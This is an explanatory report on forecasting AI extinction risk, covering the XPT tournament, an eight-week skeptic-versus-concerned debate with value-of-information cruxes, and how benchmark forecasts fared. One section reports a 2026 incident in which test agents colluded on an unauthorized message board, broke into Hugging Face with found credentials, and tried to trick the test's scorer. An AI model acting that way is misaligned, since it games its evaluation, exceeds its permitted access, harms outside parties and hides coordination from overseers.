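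Different starting points don't fully excuse the lasting disagreement, because a good Bayesian also treats another well-informed person's opinion as evidence. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten post, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% after seeing the results. He moved no further largely because the superforecasters' arguments, as McCluskey described them, seemed weak. Many participants probably discounted the other side in the same way. Selection and different starting assumptions could explain most of the original gap, and mutual distrust and a thinly spread debate could explain much of why it lasted. Participants may also have searched for confirming evidence, but we can't tell from the tournament how much difference that made.

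### Participants who predicted others well

Participants who were best at predicting what others would say, known as having high intersubjective accuracy, gave lower estimates of risk from every source. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares estimates of extinction from any cause by 2100 between the best and worst fifths of each group.

| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
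|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

Clancy suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best and still settled on lower estimates. If so, that would be a reason to trust the lower estimates.

Arithmetic alone may explain some of the pattern, though. Suppose the superforecasters assumed that everyone else agreed with them. Their median was 1%, so a person who believed 0.1% would miss it by 0.9 percentage points, and a person who believed 7% would miss it by six. Nearly all the worst predictors would then have high estimates, even if nobody understood anyone else's arguments. This does not easily explain why the best predictors among the experts were at 1.1%, well below the expert median of 6%. But participants also had to predict the superforecasters' answers, and an expert who agreed with the superforecasters would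 have found that easier.

The pattern also overlaps with Karger and colleagues' evidence for biased searching. People who were worried about AI overestimated others' forecasts, which means they had low intersubjective accuracy on that subject. It would be a mistake to count this finding both as a sign of bias and as separate evidence that the lower estimates are better.

On the short-run questions with known outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that short-run accuracy had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. An official looking for the most reliable people in the tournament would therefore lean towards low estimates by the previous measure, but towards neither side by accuracy on real events.

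### The Unjournal's evaluations

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the tournament's original report. *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) appeared on 29 July and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) on 1 August. Among other things, the evaluators wanted more statistical measures and more formal inference. The Unjournal later had the language model Claude 4.5 compare the report with the version in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. According to Claude, some of the changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but the authors had left out several major suggestions, including the statistical one. In a comment on the institute's announcement, the Unjournal said that the evaluators or Claude might be wrong about this and invited the authors to respond.

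Another commenter was surprised that the 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk were so narrow, with an upper bound for superforecasters only twice the lower one. These intervals describe how precisely the tournament measured the median opinion of people like its participants. Recruiting a thousand more superforecasters would narrow the interval, but the median could be just as far from the true risk. The interval also leaves out the effect of wording, which changed the general public's estimates enormously in a related survey.

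### Why the gap does not measure training

The tournament does not show that training AI experts in forecasting would lower their 3% estimate towards the superforecasters' 0.38%. The superforecasters had been selected for their accuracy on short-run questions in earlier tournaments, while the experts were volunteers who worked in the field. The groups also differed in profession, social circle and probably temperament, none of which an hour of instruction would change.

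To measure the effect of a forecasting course, the organizers would have had to train a random half of the experts and compare them with the other half. Lower risk estimates among the trained experts would show that their forecasts had moved closer to those of superforecasters, but not that their judgment had improved. Sarma and colleagues describe extending tournament methods to long-horizon questions as an open problem.

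The XPT suggests that these estimates are hard to shift. Participants had four months to read opposing arguments, with prizes for the most useful explanations, and most of them hardly changed their estimates. An hour's course would have to be remarkably effective to do more. But people taking a course don't have to concede an argument to a rival team, and Friedman's two-minute lesson changed officials' answers immediately. Training might move estimates of AI risk more easily than debate did, but that would be harmful if they moved in the wrong direction.

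An official can use the results without deciding which group to believe. Karger advises people to run their analysis with both groups' estimates and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of extinction from AI, and the government considers it worth the cost if it removes at least 0.1 percentage points of risk. The measure would remove 1.5 points using the experts' estimate of 3% and 0.19 points using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, so it meets the threshold either way. If the threshold were 0.5 points, the measure would meet it only on the experts' estimate, and the official would know that the decision depended on a disagreement that four months of debate had not resolved. Staff could learn to make this check in a few minutes.

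## Eight weeks of debate between AI-risk skeptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and far more time. It paid 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were worried about one to spend eight weeks finding out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the end the two groups could describe each other's arguments well but had hardly changed their estimates.

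The institute calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which each side has to describe the other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change its own. The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, while the 2024 report's subtitle refers to its "potential and pitfalls".

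### Recruitment, tasks and estimates

The skeptics came from the XPT, where each had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the institute wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended the first candidates, and the institute then looked for other AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several people in the concerned group also had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so the divide was not simply between forecasters and experts. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups is much wider than in the XPT and is a poor guide to how much typical experts and superforecasters differ.

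The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or annual world output below $1 trillion.

Skeptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organizers turned 33 of them into "flash" questions, allowing about ten minutes for each. They also set four longer questions, allowing about an hour for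 each. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

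The concerned group's median estimate fell from 250 times the skeptics' to about 170 times, but the debate probably explains little of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and the public responded to AI risk in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. One moved some probability to an AI takeover that would not count as an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Only one cited the kind of thing a forecasting course teaches, a better base rate for how often other species died out after humans appeared. Some skeptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, and the group's mean fell while its median rose.

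The extreme definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the median probability was 1% among the skeptics and 32% among the concerned group.

### Engagement and understanding

Some readers of the XPT's results had suspected that superforecasters never understood the case for AI risk, or that experts had rarely argued with a thoughtful skeptic. To check, the organizers asked all participants at the end of the debate for the three best arguments on each side.

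The lists matched closely. Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The concerned group attributed the same three points to them. Skeptics also correctly named the concerned group's main points, including fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, commercial pressure to be careless, and "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The main mismatch was over the precautionary argument that even an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it is bad enough. Skeptics often attributed this argument to the concerned participants, who rarely made it.

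Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in one part of the report and "strong" evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers compared the lists themselves. A stricter test would have asked outside judges to guess which side wrote each list. People can also summarize an argument without thinking hard about whether it is true. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics. But the skeptics had spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject, so it seems unlikely that an hour's course on the arguments would have changed their minds.

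Disputes outside AI often end inconclusively too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Measuring what a crux is worth

People might also disagree about the risk by 2100 because they expect different things to happen by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues give an extreme hypothetical example in which one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%, so they would almost agree once 2030 arrived and they knew whether it had happened.

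To look for real questions like this, the organizers asked participants how likely each crux was and what their estimate of catastrophe would be if it happened. Arithmetic supplies the estimate if it doesn't happen, because the two possible future estimates have to average out to the present one:

p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

Here p is the current estimate of the probability of catastrophe, c is the chance that the crux happens, p₁ is the estimate if it happens and p₀ is the estimate if it does not.

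The value of information is the amount by which learning the answer would reduce a person's uncertainty, on average. The measure of uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀ (1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0% or 100% and greatest at 50%. It is also the score that a forecaster expects under the logarithmic rule that Tetlock and colleagues recommend for catastrophes. The value of information is then

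VOI = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

In one of the report's examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and says she would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. The first formula implies that she would otherwise lower it to 15.7%.

| | Chance | Alice's estimate of catastrophe | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
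| Before she knows | | 20% | 0.2173 |
| The crux happens | 35% | 28% | 0.2575 |
| The crux does not happen | 65% | 15.7% | 0.1887 |
| Average once she knows | | 20% | 0.2128 |

The value of information is 0.2173 − 0.2128, or 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2173 of Alice's uncertainty, so this crux has about 2% of the maximum possible value, which puts it among the best cruxes for the median concerned participant. A crux that wouldn't change the forecast has no value. In data from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, for example, a skeptic with the alias Eve gave a deadly cyberattack before 2030 a 15% chance, but put the chance of catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attack happened.

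The most informative crux for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the median concerned participant, learning whether three of five named alignment researchers had halved their risk estimates by 2030 would be 2.4% as informative as knowing the outcome for certain. For the median skeptic, it would be uninformative. The skeptics' best crux, at about 1.2%, was whether the XPT's median superforecaster would, by 2030, put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. Participants presumably expected these people to change their minds only in response to good evidence, but an official would still need to know what that evidence might be.

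Questions about several developments that people often treat as signs of danger had no value for the median member of either group. These developments included US economic growth of 4% a year up to 2030 and a US law requiring tests of AI systems before release. A question's wording could matter more than its topic, though. One question about instrumental convergence had no value because some participants thought researchers could meet its criteria too easily, while a question about similar behaviour in more dangerous forms was among the best.

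These conditional estimates are also unstable. The organizers asked twice about a pair of incidents by 2030 in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Concerned participants' median estimate of catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they had about ten minutes to answer and 17% when they had about an hour. The second figure is lower than their estimate without any such incidents. Concerned participants tended to say that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the policy response. Training could help people notice when their answers break the first formula, as about 2% of answers did, but it might not help them predict their own reactions.

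### Why the best crux would close only 5% of the gap

A crux can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together, so the researchers also calculated how much each crux would be expected to narrow the gap between each skeptic and each concerned participant. One question was expected to narrow the gap most for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The question was whether, by the end of 2030, the evaluation group METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude that state-of-the-art AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, effectively acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated when operating "in the wild".

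The report works through the answers of a typical pair, with the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, skeptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find all three abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's two probabilities for the crux into a single probability of about 22%. Weighting the last two gaps accordingly gives an average of 21.7 points, about one point less than the present gap. The researchers report a 5.35% reduction in disagreement, measured on a logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the gap shrinks from about 22.7 to 21.7, a reduction of about 4.6%.

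All of the expected narrowing comes from the case where evaluators do not find the abilities and Yael is reassured. If they do find them, the gap widens, because Yael's estimate rises by 7.6 points and Blake's by only 0.02.

The skeptics' low starting point limits how much they can expect their estimates to change. Since a person's possible future estimates must average out to their current one, someone at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of reaching 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 20%. If skeptics thought persuasive evidence was likely to arrive, they should already have raised their estimates. The median skeptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the three abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

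These limits apply to what people expect before the outcomes are known. A surprising outcome could still change a skeptic's view considerably, and several together could change it more, but the organizers did not ask about combinations. The project may also have missed better questions. Even with a perfect set of questions for 2030, the two groups would still expect different things over the following seventy years.

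### Similar totals over different centuries

The two groups largely agreed that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

They also gave similar estimates of the total risk of serious harm from AI over the next thousand years. The organizers asked about extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

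| When one of these outcomes occurs | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in that time | 70% | 60% |

The figures are medians from separate questions, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%. The last row implies a total risk of 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the total combines very different outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, while the median skeptic gave 0.02%. But skeptics gave a higher chance than concerned participants, 4% against 2%, that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100. There is also no evidence that people can forecast a thousand years ahead. Tetlock's forecasters had already lost much of their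 accuracy about borders after 25 years.

The difference in timing would still matter to an official. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping events, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the skeptics 2450, with three of the 11 skeptics answering "never". Governments will probably have generations to learn from smaller failures if the skeptics are right, but may have only about twenty years if the concerned group is right.

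Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay after powerful AI arrives. Many important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind software, and AI would need physical abilities to control physical resources. Governments or companies might also decide not to deploy powerful AI widely. Skeptics put the chance of that outcome by 2100 at 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research itself, and that it could act in the physical world through computer systems or by paying, persuading or blackmailing people.

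The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. Every skeptic gave a lower figure than anyone in the concerned group. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. An official with more accurate growth forecasts would still not have known which of them was right.

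### Which side has to prove its case

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humans, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within a lifetime, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on safely sharing the planet with something much more intelligent than themselves.

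Skeptics pointed out that societies usually take a long time to adopt new technology, and that people have often predicted upheavals that never came, such as the computer failures many expected in 2000. They also argued that extinction by 2100 would require several things to happen. Someone would have to build AI far more capable than people, it would have to acquire goals that gave it reason to kill everyone, developers and governments would have to fail to stop it, and it would have to reach even the most remote survivors. Each step might be plausible, but all of them happening could still be very unlikely. For example, if each of the four had a 20% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 0.16%. Skeptics added that most possible goals don't require anyone's death, that violence and deception have drawbacks for an AI that uses them, and that AI trained on human writing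 may pick up human values. Above all, they distrusted long, untested theoretical arguments and said they would take demonstrations of dangerous behaviour more seriously.

The concerned group replied that survival also requires a series of events. Researchers would have to solve alignment, companies would have to use the solution despite competition, and governments would have to keep anyone else from releasing an unsafe system. If each step had a 90% chance of success, all three would succeed only 73% of the time. They argued that AI could harm people without hating them, because almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and without anyone able to switch the system off. They compared AI to the arrival of humans, which was followed by the extinction of large mammals on most continents. They thought past inventions were a poor guide because none of them could invent things.

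Multiplying the probabilities of the steps doesn't settle the matter for either side. The skeptics' total is too low if there are several routes to disaster, or if one step makes the next more likely, since an AI able to escape control is probably also better at killing people. The concerned group's total is too high as an estimate of extinction, because one failed safeguard could lead to something much milder. Their comparison with other species offers some support, but most species have survived the arrival of humans, and one concerned participant lowered an estimate after looking more closely at that base rate. The calculation mostly reproduces each side's starting assumption, which one participant described as a choice between "default-success" and "default-failure".

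Forecasting courses favour the skeptics' way of reasoning, so a course might move trainees towards the skeptics' estimates without giving them any new reason to believe them. A course could be more useful if it taught trainees to write out the steps leading to an outcome, give each step a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened, and then do the same for the opposite outcome.

This dispute may matter less for policy than the difference in forecasts suggests. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. Both probabilities may justify cheap safeguards, but they may not justify the same very expensive ones.

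### The leading crux after the Hugging Face break-in

METR has since investigated a real case of dangerous AI behaviour. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test that required them to hack programs and capture hidden "flags". Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August.

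According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

This does not resolve the leading crux, which requires evaluators to conclude that models have all three abilities. The evidence is strongest for acquiring resources, since the agents used credentials they had found and extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. Greenblatt reports no conclusion about whether they could copy themselves to outside computers and keep running there. On avoiding deactivation, commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quote OpenAI as saying that it deactivated and encrypted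 the main model after the incident. That suggests the model could not stop OpenAI from switching it off on OpenAI's own computers, but it doesn't show whether the model could have kept running elsewhere.

The investigators were not testing for these abilities. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Almost all their data came from a single week, and they could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal prototype never intended for release, so a judge would also have to decide whether it counted as "state-of-the-art". METR or a similar group has until the end of 2030 to reach a conclusion on all three abilities.

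People can also read the same incident in different ways. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. It resembles instrumental convergence, since the agents sought unauthorized access and information in order to get a test score. A commenter on LessWrong blamed much of it on the test, because the agents could not hack an estimated 30% to 40% of its programs in the intended way and so had a strong incentive to cheat. A skeptic could accept everything the investigators found and still conclude that the test was badly designed and that better monitoring would have stopped the agents.

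The break-in comes closer to resolving another of the project's cruxes, which was whether, by 2030, a developer would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior". Autonomous hacking was one of the qualifying behaviours. OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company, and OpenAI then deactivated the main model. A judge would still need to know what the model cost and decide whether hacking counts as autonomous when it arises from a hacking test.

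In 2023 the median skeptic gave this crux a 5% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 30%. If it has happened, it favours the concerned group's forecast by six to one, though it would be unfair to judge the groups on one question picked afterwards from more than thirty. Participants also estimated in 2023 how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the crux happened. The skeptics' median was 0.2% and the concerned group's was 30%. If they kept to those answers, both groups would be more worried than before and the gap between them would be wider.

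## How the tournament's short-term AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, though most of the cruxes from the 2023 debate may not be resolved until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in September 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

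### AI progress and climate technology

Four of the resolved questions concerned tests of AI. Three used the benchmarks MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level) and QuALITY (questions that test understanding of long passages). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

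The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, so higher is better.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. The same advances in language models raised all four results. If the four count as a single surprise, they favour the experts by about 2.8 to 1, the typical ratio on one question, which is fairly weak evidence. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the outcomes were independent.

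Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, experts more than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

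Specialists in both AI and hydrogen expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The AI experts may have understood language models better, or people who work on a technology may generally be optimistic about it, and that optimism happened to be right about AI and wrong about hydrogen. Four closely related AI results are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### Equal scores overall

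The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. If scores followed a bell curve, the average member of the best group would have beaten about 57% of the worst group. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put the typical member of that sample at about the third percentile of the tournament.

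The overall scores could hide a large difference in accuracy on AI because only four of the 38 questions were about AI. Suppose experts were half a standard deviation more accurate than superforecasters on those four and equally accurate on the other 34. Their overall advantage would be about 0.05 standard deviations, too small to detect. If they were instead 0.06 standard deviations less accurate on the other 34, the overall advantage would disappear.

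Errors can cancel out among AI questions too. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions about AI and found that forecasters had no overall tendency to guess too high or too low. But they had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. An official who saw only the overall result might conclude that the benchmark forecasts needed no adjustment. Prieto also doubts that some of the overestimated quantities are informative about AI. For example, one was based on a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

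Individual XPT participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. According to the institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Both rules are crude versions of the usual advice to start from past cases, so the result gives that advice some support. But "no change" may still be a poor forecast for an AI benchmark, where the record may double in a year.

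Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than belonging to either group did. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. A policy team can easily get some of this benefit by having everyone write down a probability before discussion and then taking the median. But if nearly everyone expects AI to improve too slowly, the median will also be too low.

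### Short-run accuracy and estimates of extinction

The institute found near-zero correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100. These results rule out a strong relationship but not a modest one. In a sample of 100 people, for example, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2.

Allowing for luck widens that range. If luck explained half of the variation in scores, the correlation between skill and risk estimates could be as large as 0.28 in either direction. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of forecasting competitions, found that psychological tests help predict who will forecast well when forecasters have little past performance. Past performance becomes the better predictor only as more of it accumulates.

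The mix of subjects is another limitation, because someone can be good at forecasting the price of hydrogen without any insight into AI. A better test would compare people's AI-risk estimates with their accuracy on AI questions alone, but it would need many more AI questions than have resolved so far.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a newer survey, covers 421 people who forecast benchmark scores, company revenue and other measures of AI for the end of 2025. The half who expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers were about as accurate as those who expected such machines later. But 90% of the sample expected them by 2040, so the survey provides almost no evidence about people who think they are a century away.

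The XPT results should therefore change an official's estimate of extinction only slightly. If the official had trusted the superforecasters and the AI experts equally, evidence of 2.8 to 1 in the experts' favour would raise the weight on the experts' view from 50% to about 74%. The weighted average of the two groups' estimates of AI-caused extinction (0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts) would then rise from 1.7% to 2.3%. Even this increase assumes that the people who were right about benchmarks are also more likely to be right about extinction, which the near-zero correlations do not support.

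More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute hopes to learn from the 2030 results whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views of the long-run risks.

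### Steinhardt's benchmark contests, 2021 to 2023

Forecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU before the XPT began. In August 2021, the research group of Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

The tournament's forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%, both outside their 90% intervals. Their forecast for a video-recognition benchmark was also slightly too low. On the fourth benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading images, they predicted 70.4% and the result was 66.6%.

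The MATH result came from a Google model called Minerva and appeared on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited another day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' longer-term prediction of 52% by June 2025 would still have been much too low, since the best score had reached 94.8% by the start of that year, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

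Steinhardt, who had expected even slower progress than the contestants, then made forecasts for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes how his research group spent an hour on them. Members listed considerations, looked up past results, made initial forecasts, then discussed and revised them. They used several methods that forecasting courses teach, such as checking base rates and estimating the same quantity in more than one way. Steinhardt also took into account that his earlier forecasts had been too low, and moved the MATH forecast towards the Metaculus community's.

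| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Record in June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind's median for June 2023, as of July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median for June 2023 | 73% | 82% |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Hypermind's forecasters were much more accurate on MATH than they had been the year before. They did worse on MMLU, where their median forecast of 72.5% was 14 points too low, compared with 10 points the year before. Steinhardt had warned in advance that 72.5% looked too low, because a model that combined the strengths of two existing ones would already score about 74%. A participant in both this contest and the XPT suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had led less informed forecasters to keep their forecasts too close to those scores.

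*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranks the Metaculus crowd and the research group's forecast first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. XPT participants had not been asked about 2023, so Steinhardt judged them by comparing their forecasts for 2024 with newer Metaculus forecasts. In the institute's later scoring, the experts also did better than the superforecasters on both benchmarks.

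Some of the superforecasters' errors came from out-of-date information. In the XPT's first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the Minerva result, perhaps because it came out so close to the deadline. They raised their forecasts in the later stages. A habit of checking the latest record before forecasting would have alerted them to Minerva, which training in probability would not have done.

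*Language models surprised us*, a 2023 review of these forecasts, concludes that machine-learning researchers seem to be getting better at anticipating benchmark progress, but the evidence is weak. Steinhardt's forecasts improved, but on only two questions, and he also wrote the questions and judged the answers. Most of the XPT's experts had not taken part in the first contest, so their forecasts aren't evidence that anyone learned from it.

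Still, the hour that Steinhardt's group spent is probably the closest thing in these contests to a short forecasting course for AI researchers. Steinhardt came away more optimistic that experts can forecast accurately "given a bit of training and the correct incentives". Practice may also have helped Steinhardt allow for extreme results. Steinhardt and the XPT's experts had almost the same median forecast for MATH in 2024, about 80%, but Steinhardt gave a higher probability to a very high score and credits earlier calibration practice for this.

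### One benchmark and three starting points

Forecasting courses teach people to start from past cases, but people can draw very different forecasts from the same cases. On 30 June 2022, someone forecasting the best MMLU score a year later could have looked up three earlier results, all from models given only a few example questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in July 2020, Gopher 60.0% in December 2021 and Chinchilla 67.5% in March 2022.

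The simplest starting point for a forecast is the current record of 67.5%. Another is the average gain over the whole period, which was 23.6 points in about 20 months, or 14.0 points a year. But progress had sped up from 11.7 points a year between GPT-3 and Gopher to 24.7 points a year between Gopher and Chinchilla, so a forecaster could also have used the faster rate.

| Starting point | Expected gain in a year | Forecast for June 2023 | Error against the result of 86.4% |
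|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 points | 67.5% | 18.9 points too low |
| Past yearly gain | 14.0 points | 81.5% | 4.9 points too low |
| Accelerating gain | 24.7 points | 92.2% | 5.8 points too high |

The forecasts span almost 25 points, although all three use the same short history. The accelerating forecast depends on a single improvement over less than four months. If the forecaster had assumed that the rate would double again, the forecast would have been an impossible 117%.

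Extending the past gain would have worked much less well on MATH. Steinhardt calculated that a straight line from the 2021 score through Minerva's would reach about 85% in June 2023, more than 15 points too high. Predicting no change would have been 19 points too low. Steinhardt then looked at other benchmarks, which often showed a huge early gain followed by slower progress, and guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their earlier rate. That gave 71%, and the result was 69.6%. A similar adjustment for MMLU, using 75% of the past rate and counting the improvement available from combining existing models, gave 85%. Both estimates were within two points of the result, but the 60% and 75% were guesses, and two successes are too few to show that they are reliable rules.

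In 2021, MATH was too new to have a trend to extend. A forecaster who treated the existing score as the only relevant history would have predicted about 7% for the following year. A forecaster who looked at the history of other new benchmarks could have predicted a much higher score. Scores on LAMBADA, an earlier test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within about a year of its publication, almost the same jump that MATH scores later made. LAMBADA is an easy choice in hindsight, but a forecaster in 2021 might just as reasonably have picked a benchmark that improved slowly.

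### Whether to blame the lesson or the class

The large errors are better explained by choosing a poor comparison class, or using a good one with old data, than by the advice to start from one. Forecasters who used the histories of similar benchmarks, kept up with the latest results and considered several rates of progress could do well, as Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did in 2023. But a course that tells trainees to find a comparison class without teaching them how to choose one leaves out the hardest part.

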